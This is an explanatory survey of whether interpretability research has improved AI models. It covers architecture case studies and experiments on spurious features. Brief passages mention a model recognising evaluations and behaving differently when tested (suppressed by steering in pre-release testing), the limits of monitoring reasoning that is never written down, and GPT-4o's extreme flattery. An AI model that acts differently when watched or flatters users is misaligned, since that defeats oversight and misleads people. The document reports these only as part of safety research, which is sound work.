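# How Far Interpretability Findings Have Led to Better or Safer AI Models

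## What it means for an interpretability finding to improve a model

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, usually by examining the model's internals. It is needed because a modern language model picks its next word using billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. Developers don't write the rules themselves, and the finished weights come with no explanation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces focused study of language networks back to 2016. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts and the computations they carry out, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

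Many interpretability researchers hope that understanding a model will help people make it more accurate, more reliable or safer. Judging whether that has happened requires defining a few terms and setting a stricter standard for success than finding something interesting inside a network.

### Inside the network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers and passes the results to the next. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with the input. For example, the model computes different activations for "bank" in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

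Attention, a central part of the Transformer architecture behind most current language models, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention units, or heads. Given the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B because certain heads, called induction heads, find an earlier A and copy the token that followed it.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Some combination of numbers might be high whenever the text is in French. Features rarely match single neurons (the individual units of a layer), since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The activations for "Paris metro" might become 2 parts "France", 1.5 parts "railways" and a remainder that the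 dictionary fails to capture.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present. Given the activations for a thousand sentences labeled "true" or "false", it may learn to label new sentences correctly. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Early probing studies often lacked a sensible comparison, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model.

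Attribution methods score how much each training example, internal component or part of the input contributed to an output. On a chest X-ray, the highest scores might fall on a patch of lung or on a hospital's stamp in the corner.

Steering changes behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in activation space while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Researchers often find a steering direction by running the model on polite text and on rude text, then subtracting the average rude activations from the average polite ones to get a rough "politeness" direction. In a made-up example with two numbers instead of the usual thousands, adding the direction (0, 1) at strength −3 to the activation (1, 4) gives (1, 1). Steering lasts only while the direction is being added. Model editing makes a lasting change to selected weights, to alter a specific fact or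 behaviour without general retraining. For example, an edit might make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without changing its other answers about Paris.

### From a finding to an improvement

A success requires a finding about the model, an action that someone took because of it, a measurement of the action's effect, and a comparison of that effect with the ordinary baseline. The baseline is the best result from methods that don't look inside the model, such as prompting, fine-tuning or behavioural testing.

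Findings can be wrong and still look persuasive. Sam Marks (2025), in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, retells the story of saliency maps, attribution images that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. On a photograph of a bird, a map seemed to pick out the silhouette, the eye and the beak. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing at all, and the pictures looked just as convincing. The maps were apparently doing something close to edge detection. (Marks adds that they may have earned their keep elsewhere, by exposing labels written into some of the images in a dataset.)

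For a finding to count as improving a model, the action that improved the model has to depend on the finding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. It is hard to know what people would have done without the insight. A designer may cite a paper on network internals as the inspiration for a change that trial and error had already suggested, and readers can't tell this from the citation. A finding may also be put to use only later. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described some of a Transformer's layers as a kind of key-value memory without recommending any specific use for the idea, and other researchers later built editing methods on it.

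The effect of a finding on a model needs to be measured by a standard from outside interpretability. Marks asks for a task whose goal makes no reference to the field, such as making the model more honest. Finding the circuit for a behaviour doesn't qualify, because only an interpretability method could do it. Orgad and colleagues add that an intervention should be specific and should generalise. For example, if a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the review's tone but not its facts, and the result should hold with a different random seed or model.

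Researchers have most often been lenient with themselves in choosing what to compare their methods with. Orgad and colleagues use "grading on a curve" to describe comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Marks wants a "fair fight", in which researchers give ordinary methods the same data and access. For example, they should compare a new technique for making a model honest with a plain instruction to be honest, a prompt with a few honest examples, and fine-tuning on the honesty data. They should also compare it with the best existing baseline, which may not be one its inventors thought of. Marks gives a cautionary example from his own work. He and his colleagues had a method for stopping a classifier of professional biographies from relying on gender, but he later learned that deleting the gendered words from the training text worked about as well.

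### A worked example

In this invented example, a clinic uses a model to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine, and the model misclassifies 10% of a 1,000-message test set. Researchers apply an attribution method and find that the model relies on an irrelevant cue, the signature that one ward's phones automatically add to each message. When they suppress the internal feature for that signature, the error rate falls to 7%. A colleague instead fine-tunes the original model (trains it a little further) on the clinic's labelled messages, without examining its internals, and lowers the error rate to 6.5%.

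The example supports the link from the finding to its effect. Thirty fewer errors in a thousand is unlikely to be chance, and the drop is some evidence that the researchers had identified a real cause, especially if suppressing a few randomly chosen features does not produce a similar drop. But the example does not show that looking inside the model was worth the effort, because a developer who had the labels and cared only about this error rate would fine-tune the model instead.

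Fine-tuning isn't clearly better either. The gap is 0.5 percentage points (five messages in a thousand), with a standard error of about 1.1 points. With separate test sets, each method would need roughly 20,000 messages for a gap that size to reach two standard errors. The error rate also doesn't measure cost or damage to other abilities. Using both fixes together might reduce errors to 5%, and the comparison that matters would then be between the combination and fine-tuning alone.

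The result also depends on where the test messages came from. Suppose a second clinic's phones add no signature, and there the fine-tuned model gets 12% wrong and the repaired model 7.5%, reversing the earlier result. Marks predicts a pattern of this sort in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025). He argues that if developers can easily observe a fault in a model's behaviour, interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary training methods at fixing it. Interpretability might help more where something prevents those methods from working. His example is a set of chest X-rays in which every pneumonia case comes from one hospital and every healthy case from another. More training on those images makes the model better at telling the hospitals apart, and collecting better images could mean moving sick patients around.

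### "Actionable" findings

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable when what it reveals about a model helps people decide what to do in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability itself, such as better performance or improved safety. In their account, actionability varies along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that a result "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested hypothesis to systematic measurement.

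The 2021 key-value account of Transformer layers scores low on both concreteness and testing. A precise but untested proposal for checking a scientific model scores high on concreteness alone. Methods that use the key-value account to edit facts score high on both, because their inventors specified the change and measured it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post to the paper, describes most existing work as vague and untested.

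Being actionable is a weaker standard than completing the four-link chain. The clinic's repair is concrete and validated, so it would count as actionable even though fine-tuning did slightly better on the same test. Orgad and colleagues ask for a comparison with prompting and fine-tuning when evaluating actionable work, but their definition doesn't require one. Many results could therefore be actionable even if interpretability beat the alternative in only a few cases.

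### Better models, safer models and safer systems

"Improve" is also ambiguous. A model can become better by making fewer mistakes, or safer by doing less harm, for example by complying with fewer dangerous requests or deceiving its users less often. Greater capability does not guarantee safety and can reduce it, since a more capable model may also be more useful to a criminal. Orgad and colleagues count both kinds of improvement, but report that some researchers regard safety as the only proper goal of interpretability and see performance gains as a dual-use problem.

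A company can also make a system safer without changing the model's weights. It might run a probe on the activations in each conversation and block the reply when the probe detects a request for help with a weapon. The public is better protected, but only while the probe is in use. An audit is less direct, because it improves the developer's knowledge of the model and affects the model or its users only if the developer then retrains, restricts or delays the model.

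The ordinary baseline differs from case to case, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one.

| What improves | Example | Ordinary method to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The model's performance | Fewer urgent messages go astray | Fine-tuning on the same labels |
| The model's safety | The model complies with fewer dangerous requests | Safety training on example conversations |
| The system around an unchanged model | A probe blocks dangerous replies | A classifier that works from the text alone |
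| The developer's knowledge | An audit uncovers a hidden flaw | Behavioural tests and close reading of outputs |

### Which work counts as interpretability

Which findings count also depends on how an author defines interpretability. Marks defines it narrowly as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. His *Principles* therefore excludes a probe used only as a black-box classifier, because people can act on its warnings without understanding that computation. It also excludes reading a model's written reasoning, because that does not examine the model's internals.

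Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the company's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, classifies research by whether it uses the model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. The team defines mechanistic interpretability as work that does both. One of its leading examples of useful research falls outside that definition. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it was being tested, to see how it behaved without that awareness. The DeepMind team admires the project but labels it "model internals but not interpretability" because its purpose was control. Counting it as an interpretability success therefore requires a wider definition than the team's.

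In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University defines interpretability much more broadly. He argues that major innovations in AI all rest on extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that such analysis is interpretability work even when it is "free-form, ad hoc" and relies on intuition. He includes the studies of how Transformers represent word order, which helped make it possible for models to handle very long texts. By this definition, interpretability has shaped nearly all progress in AI, though a narrower definition would credit much of that progress to ordinary engineering by people who looked carefully at their networks.

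Potts does not apply the broad meaning consistently. He writes that developers used free-form analysis to find the root causes of extreme flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet he lists the episode as one in which interpretability played no known part. The two judgements are consistent if only analysis of a network's internals counts, but that definition might also exclude some of the informal work behind past innovations. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that people sometimes use "mechanistic interpretability" for whatever a particular research community produces, so the same experiment may qualify or not depending on who ran it. A tally of successes therefore means little unless it states what sort of analysis led to each change.

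### The dispute

Critics hold that interpretability research has largely failed to meet its own goals. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of mechanistic work have produced no insight into how AI systems behave. Orgad and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that they outperform the alternatives. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that present-day safety work needs these methods because tests that rely on outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If he is right, a method that does worse than ordinary testing on one generation of models could do better on the next, whereas if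 the critics are right, ordinary methods will keep doing the job with fewer resources. Resolving the disagreement requires evidence of how often examining the internals of a real model has led to a better result than competent people would have reached without doing so.

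## Case histories: architectures changed after researchers looked inside

Much of the evidence that interpretability is useful concerns architecture, the design of a network's computations, which is fixed before training sets the weights. Most of the successes Potts lists for the field are architectural changes: a redesigned image classifier, alternatives to the Transformer inspired by induction heads, extra tokens in vision models, and improvements that followed the study of attention.

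When designers look inside a network, change a part because of what they saw and get a lower error rate, their case is good evidence that interpretability can lead to a better model. It is much weaker evidence of how often this works, or of whether the designers needed to look inside, because there is usually no second team that tried to improve the same network without looking.

### Filters in an image classifier

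In 2012 a network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate, the share of images whose correct label was not among its five best guesses, was 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. AlexNet's filters were 11 pixels square and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

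Researchers can display a convolutional network's first-layer filters as small images, but not its deeper ones. To see what the deeper layers respond to, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations back to the input. They picked one activation in a deep layer, set the others in that layer to zero, and approximately reversed each operation until they had an image of the pattern that triggered the activation.

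The method exposed two faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They cut the first-layer filters to 7 pixels and the stride to 2, then retrained. The error rate of a single network fell from 18.1% (their own replication of AlexNet) to 16.5%, or about 800 fewer mistakes on the 50,000 validation images.

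The finding clearly came first here, and the change follows from it, but the 1.6-point drop in error can't be credited to that change alone. Zeiler and Fergus also restored many connections in the middle layers that Krizhevsky's team had left out when splitting the network across two graphics cards, and they capped the size of the filters after noticing that a few came to dominate during training. They then widened the middle layers, a change they don't credit to any visualisation, and the error rate dropped another half point to 16.0%.

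Each training run took around 12 days, so one card could test perhaps 30 designs a year, and a visualisation that pointed directly to the stride was useful. But ordinary experiments soon went further. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014) describes controlled comparisons that varied depth, filter size and number of filters while holding computing time fixed. It reports an error rate of 11.8%, against 16.0% for AlexNet, from a network that also ran 20% faster. The network's designers had another year of published work to draw on, possibly including the 2013 visualisations, so their result doesn't prove that trial and error alone would have found the smaller stride, though it suggests that finding it that way wouldn't have taken much longer.

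### Induction heads and the rivals of attention

An induction head relies on an attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds information to each token's representation about the token before it, and the induction head uses this to find tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the induction head at the next "Harry" attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. The heads form at the same point in training at which in-context learning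 suddenly improves.

The finding interested people who wanted to replace attention. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

This takes little compute, but if A and B are the same for every token, the model can't keep one token and drop another based on their content.

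Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, cited Olsson and colleagues as the reason for their induction test, in which a special mark appears in a string and again at the end, and the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. In a second test, associative recall, the model is given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer "2". Earlier state space models did poorly on the induction test, so they designed a layer, H3, to pass both. It combines a state space model that holds the last few tokens with another that stores information over the whole text. Multiplying signals together lets the layer store the "2" because it follows an "a", and output it when "a" appears again.

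The researchers then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better).

| Design | Induction test, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8 | 24.0 |
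| H3 | 100 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer, and of all the cases here, it is the one where a mechanistic finding led most directly to a new design. But the results don't fit that account perfectly. Gated State Spaces scored close to chance (5%) on the induction test, yet did better on web text than S4D. With two ordinary attention layers added, it came within 0.2 points of the H3 version, so the new layer gave almost no benefit in models that kept a little attention.

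The synthetic tests were also too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that H3-type designs, which pass these tests, still trailed attention by up to 2.1 perplexity points on real text. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that completed an uncommon word pair that had already appeared in the text. On those tokens, a Transformer with 70 million parameters beat a rival model with 1.4 billion. Each string in the synthetic tests had required only one recall, with a tiny vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances.

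Arora and colleagues found this by sorting the models' errors, which doesn't require examining their internals. They trace associative recall to work from 1969, long before anyone had described induction heads, but they credit Olsson and colleagues, among others, with arguing that this skill predicts in-context learning.

Their analysis led to another design, Based, which *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Based combines an approximation of attention over the whole text, which takes little compute, with exact attention over roughly the last 64 tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Mamba, the strongest earlier design of its kind, by an average of 6.22 percentage points on three tasks that need recall, and it generated text up to 24 times faster than a well-optimised Transformer. It did not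 match the Transformer's recall. On one information-extraction task, Based scored 24%, Mamba 13% and the Transformer 73%. Potts counts Based among the gains from research on induction heads, but the paper gives the recall gap measured in *Zoology* as its motivation and cites Olsson and colleagues only in passing.

Credit for Mamba is harder still to assign. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let each token influence how the state changes. In the simplest version, the model computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the current token, and then:

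new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × current token

When g = 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory, and when g = 1, it wipes the memory and starts afresh. In models of about 350 million parameters, making the update depend on the input cut perplexity from 10.93 to 8.71. A small Mamba trained on strings of 256 tokens also solved an induction task perfectly on strings of a million tokens, while no other design worked on strings more than twice its training length.

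Induction heads supplied a target and a test for this design, but Orgad and colleagues' claim that they "directly influenced" it probably overstates their part in the mechanism. Gu and Dao name induction heads as one of two tasks that shaped their intuition. The other adapts a memory test already in use by 2016. Gu and Dao tie the most important input-dependent parameter to the gates of older recurrent networks, and they mention a 2020 attempt at a special case of the same idea, made before induction heads were discovered. They explain that designers had avoided input-dependent updates because they were slow to compute. A large part of their contribution was an algorithm that made these updates fast.

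### Attention sinks

A chatbot that runs all day can't store a record of every earlier token, because its memory fills up. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that keeping only the most recent records fails badly. With a window of 1,024 tokens, Meta's Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book. Its performance collapsed when the first tokens of the text dropped out of the window.

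They plotted where the model's attention went and saw that, above the bottom two layers, its heads gave a great deal of it to the first token, whatever that token happened to be. They named such tokens attention sinks and blamed softmax, the formula that turns a head's raw scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to it. If the first token scores 5 and three others score 0, the first gets 98% of the weight and the others get about 0.7% each. If the first token is then deleted, the others rise to 33% each, about fifty times the weight they had when the head had learned to ignore them.

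The repair, called StreamingLLM, was to keep the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020. Perplexity fell to 5.40. When the researchers replaced those four tokens with line breaks it was still only 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Several models then ran stably over 4 million tokens. A workable alternative already existed, which was to recompute the whole window for every new token. It gave about the same quality, so the gain was in speed, by a factor of up to 22.2. (The model still forgets anything that has left the window, apart from the first four tokens.)

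Researchers saw the failure first, then inspected the model, then repaired it. An engineer who noticed when the collapse began might well have tried keeping the first few tokens without plotting the attention. The explanation was more useful for the next step, building a sink into the model. Xiao and colleagues trained small, 160-million-parameter models from scratch. One with a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text reached a perplexity of 18.01 with that as the only initial token retained. A standard model needed more than one initial token to reach 18.05.

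OpenAI put a related idea into gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ (e^b + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

With b = 5, the three unimportant tokens in the example stay at 0.7% each even after the first token has gone. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) identifies the same device in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Attention sinks therefore have the clearest link to recently released models of any case here. OpenAI likens its term to attention sinks and to an earlier proposal, off-by-one attention, which adds 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's description of the architecture does not compare the model with and without the term, so it doesn't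 show how much the term helps.

Evidence also suggests that the explanation was incomplete. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the smaller gpt-oss model still has sinks at the first token, especially in its middle layers. The researchers hypothesize that a sink both absorbs surplus attention and lets the model add a roughly constant vector to its output. OpenAI's term absorbs attention but doesn't supply such a vector, so the model may still be using the first token to supply one.

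Alibaba's Qwen team got rid of the sinks in another way. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes multiplying the output of attention by a gate, a set of numbers computed from the current token, many of them close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks, and gated variants consistently performed better than the baseline. But the researchers attribute the gains to greater expressiveness and to the sparsity of the gates, and they describe discovering the loss of the sinks while comparing variants. If so, the design came from trial and error, and analysis of the models' internals helped explain it afterwards.

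### Registers in vision models

A vision transformer treats small patches of an image as its tokens. In 2023 Darcet and colleagues examined several of these models and found a few tokens with abnormally large activations, mostly on patches of plain background. They concluded that the models were reusing these uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. As a result, the tokens no longer reliably described what was in their patches. The researchers then trained the models with a few additional tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The abnormal activations moved out of the patches, which made the models' internal maps cleaner.

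In 2025 Jiang and colleagues obtained a similar effect without retraining, which spares people who already have a trained model considerable work. They located a small set of neurons responsible for the large activations and redirected those activations to an extra, untrained token while the model ran. Trial and error seems unlikely to have produced this method, since it requires intervening on particular neurons. The original registers could more easily have been a lucky guess, because a spare token is easy to try, and Xiao and colleagues proposed one for language models in the same year as the registers.

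### Assigning credit after the fact

Researchers write their introductions once they know what worked, so a paper that presents a design as the result of an observation may not describe how the work went. Later authors may simplify the story further, as seems to have happened with Mamba. Dated laboratory notes would make it easier to judge how much looking inside the network contributed. So would an experiment in which two teams with the same budget tried to improve the same network and only one could examine its internals, but neither kind of evidence is available for any of the four cases.

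A worse problem is that failed attempts may go unreported. Suppose that 200 teams look inside a network, notice something odd and change the design because of it. If 5% of arbitrary changes help, 10 of these teams will succeed even if what they saw was worthless. If only those 10 publish, the record will consist of 10 case histories in which an insight preceded an improvement. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Zeiler and Fergus write that they explored different architectures, but their account of using visualisation to choose one describes only changes that worked.

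Some successful papers also report disappointing results. Xiao and colleagues tested off-by-one attention, which follows from the same diagnosis as their placeholder token. With one initial token retained, the off-by-one model's perplexity was 19.90, worse than the standard model's 18.49. The researchers had to train models with both remedies to learn which was better. An observation of this kind can shorten the list of things to try, which is valuable when each trial is expensive, but researchers still have to run the trials. Orgad and colleagues, who would like interpretability to guide design, say that architectural improvements still come largely from trial and error.

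These doubts apply more to some cases than to others. Chance is unlikely to explain H3's gains, because the researchers predicted which abilities were missing, built a layer to supply them and saw the improvement on both the synthetic tests and real text. Chance is also unlikely to explain StreamingLLM's improvement, since perplexity fell from thousands to about 5. The 2013 image classifier's 1.6-point gain could more easily have come from a good guess or from the other changes made at the same time.

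### The Bitter Lesson

Even a design based entirely on interpretability findings might not stay useful for long. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Sceptics of interpretability argue that whatever a researcher learns by studying one network and builds into the next is hand-crafted knowledge of this kind, which a bigger, simpler network will make obsolete.

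Some of these architectures were soon surpassed. Zeiler and Fergus warned that without understanding, the development of better models "is reduced to trial-and-error", but within about a year trial and error had produced a much better classifier than theirs. Mamba soon outperformed H3, which was built around two specific tests. Mamba has a more general rule and learns during training what to remember. In Gu and Dao's comparison, H3 had a perplexity of 10.30 and Mamba 8.69 (lower is better).

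Potts replies that a proposal informed by interpretability doesn't have to be highly customised. His example is again the research on word order in Transformers. Early models gave each position in the text its own code, and researchers who studied how this limited the models devised schemes that scaled better. Potts argues that enlarging the old scheme would not have been enough. In his view, careful analysis can find what stops a general method from scaling, without building any knowledge of language into the network. The example depends on his broad definition of interpretability.

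The softmax term in gpt-oss is a better example for his purposes, because it followed work on the internals of trained models. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds 2,304 learned parameters to a model with 117 billion. Training sets their values, and they encode no human knowledge of grammar or facts. Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect a bigger model to make such a change obsolete, since the constraint it relaxes comes from the softmax formula and applies at any model size. However, there is no published measurement of how much the model gained from the change.

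## Experiments on finding and removing spurious features

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Experiments on such cues test interpretability more fairly than the history of architectures does. Researchers can plant a cue in the data, so they know what a good explanation should show, and they can measure accuracy on examples where the cue no longer works. They can also try several repairs on the same model. Most of the successes involve cues that somebody already suspected. There is much weaker evidence that explanations help with the harder task of discovering new ones.

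### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that serves as a benchmark for image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on it, a deep neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both did well on the test images. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that takes the classifier's output score and passes it back through the model, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed, until every pixel has a share:

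relevance of pixel 1 + relevance of pixel 2 + … = score for "horse"

A heatmap showed the deep network's relevance on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was mostly in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a small line of text crediting the picture's origin. Nobody had noticed these tags, which were distinctive of horse pictures. The shortcut also worked on the test pictures, so test accuracy did not reveal it.

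Since a convincing heatmap can be wrong, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that classifier's "horse" prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Neither test requires access to the model's internals, but the heatmap helped them choose what to cut and paste.

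Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. In 1907, the horse was found to be responding to the examiner's body language.

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar heatmaps so a person only has to look at a few clusters. For aeroplanes, it exposed a cue that they had missed when checking by hand. The deep network was using the padding added at the borders to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, which confirmed the finding, but a single case doesn't show how many other cues the program would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

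### Penalties, corrections and projections

Lapuschkin and colleagues diagnosed the fault without repairing it. A method for repairs already existed. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had a person mark the irrelevant parts of each input and then trained the model to be insensitive to them. The gradient at a pixel measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, so they added the squared gradients to the quantity that training minimises (along with a standard penalty on large weights):

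loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (gradient)² over the marked pixels

One experiment used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit (255 − 25 × digit, so white for 0 and nearly black for 9). In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When the network was penalized during training for relying on the squares, its test accuracy was about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on digits without squares.

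However, a user who can mark the square could randomise its pixels in the training data instead of using the gradient penalty. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried both remedies on pictures of clothing with similar squares. Test accuracy was 48% without any correction and 85% with the penalty. Adding one copy of each training image with the square's pixels randomised raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%, matching the penalty. The explanation still showed which pixels to randomise, but in this experiment a program that always marked the right pixels took the place of the user.

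Schramowski and colleagues also used the penalty on a deep network that had learned to rely on the horse tag. Its heatmaps then no longer highlighted the tag, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. A fall on test pictures that still have tags could mean that the network had lost its shortcut or that the penalty had damaged the network. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on untagged pictures.

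Their experiment on sugar beet is more informative. They used a camera that records many wavelengths to photograph discs of healthy and diseased leaf on a nutrient gel. A network told the two apart with 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because some of the diseased leaves look healthy to the eye. Attribution maps showed that it recognised diseased samples by the gel around them. A biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the team retrained the network with a penalty for relying on it. Accuracy fell to 95%. They had no test images without the cue, so they replaced the background with an average colour. When they used the average of whole images, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the retrained one scored 82%. When they used the average of the background alone, the scores were 81% and 87%. The retraining worked less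 well on ordinary colour photographs, where no penalty setting made the network ignore the background completely.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, object that penalizing a model for its attribution maps might only hide the cue. Other researchers had altered models so that their attribution maps changed while their predictions stayed the same. Anders and colleagues instead collect the model's activations on images with and without the cue, train a linear classifier to separate them, and treat the classifier's weights as the cue's direction. One version of the method removes that direction from the finished model's activations. Another adds the cue to training images of every class, so that it no longer predicts the class, and trains the model further. They report that these repairs significantly reduced reliance on artifacts in datasets that included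 everyday objects, faces and skin lesions.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a group of directions that reflected a model's reliance on Chinese characters in its images. A random image with the characters scored higher on this group than a random image without them about 91% of the time. But the groups the researchers identified as spurious also contained some legitimate evidence, which removing them would discard.

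### SHIFT and the biographies

These repairs all require someone to identify the cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) designed a method called SHIFT for cases where nobody has identified the cue and no training example separates it from the task.

They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could score perfectly on it by learning only gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was linear and used the activations of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model.

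The researchers used SAEs to find the language model's features, then estimated how much each one contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies:

effect of a feature = error with the feature set to zero − error with the feature intact

They approximated each feature's effect from gradients because rerunning the model for every feature would take too long. This identified 67 influential features. For each one, they read the passages of general web text and other documents that activated it most strongly, and checked which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same lopsided data.

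In the table, the gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier's answers don't depend on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession, % | Gender, % | Worst group, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
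| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT clearly outperformed concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier's only inputs are measures of how closely a text's activations match each concept on a list. With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, though it used no balanced labels. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of balanced labels. The researchers abandoned an attempt to run SHIFT on single neurons because nearly all of them were uninterpretable.

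But the experiment was not a blind test of discovery, because Marks and colleagues had chosen gender as the confound and judged the features themselves. They tested only one cue, one pair of professions and one very small model. They also did not compare their method with deleting gendered words from the training text, an ordinary remedy that Marks later learned worked about as well. That remedy requires knowing that gender is the problem, but a developer would probably notice if all the professors in the data were men and all the nurses were women.

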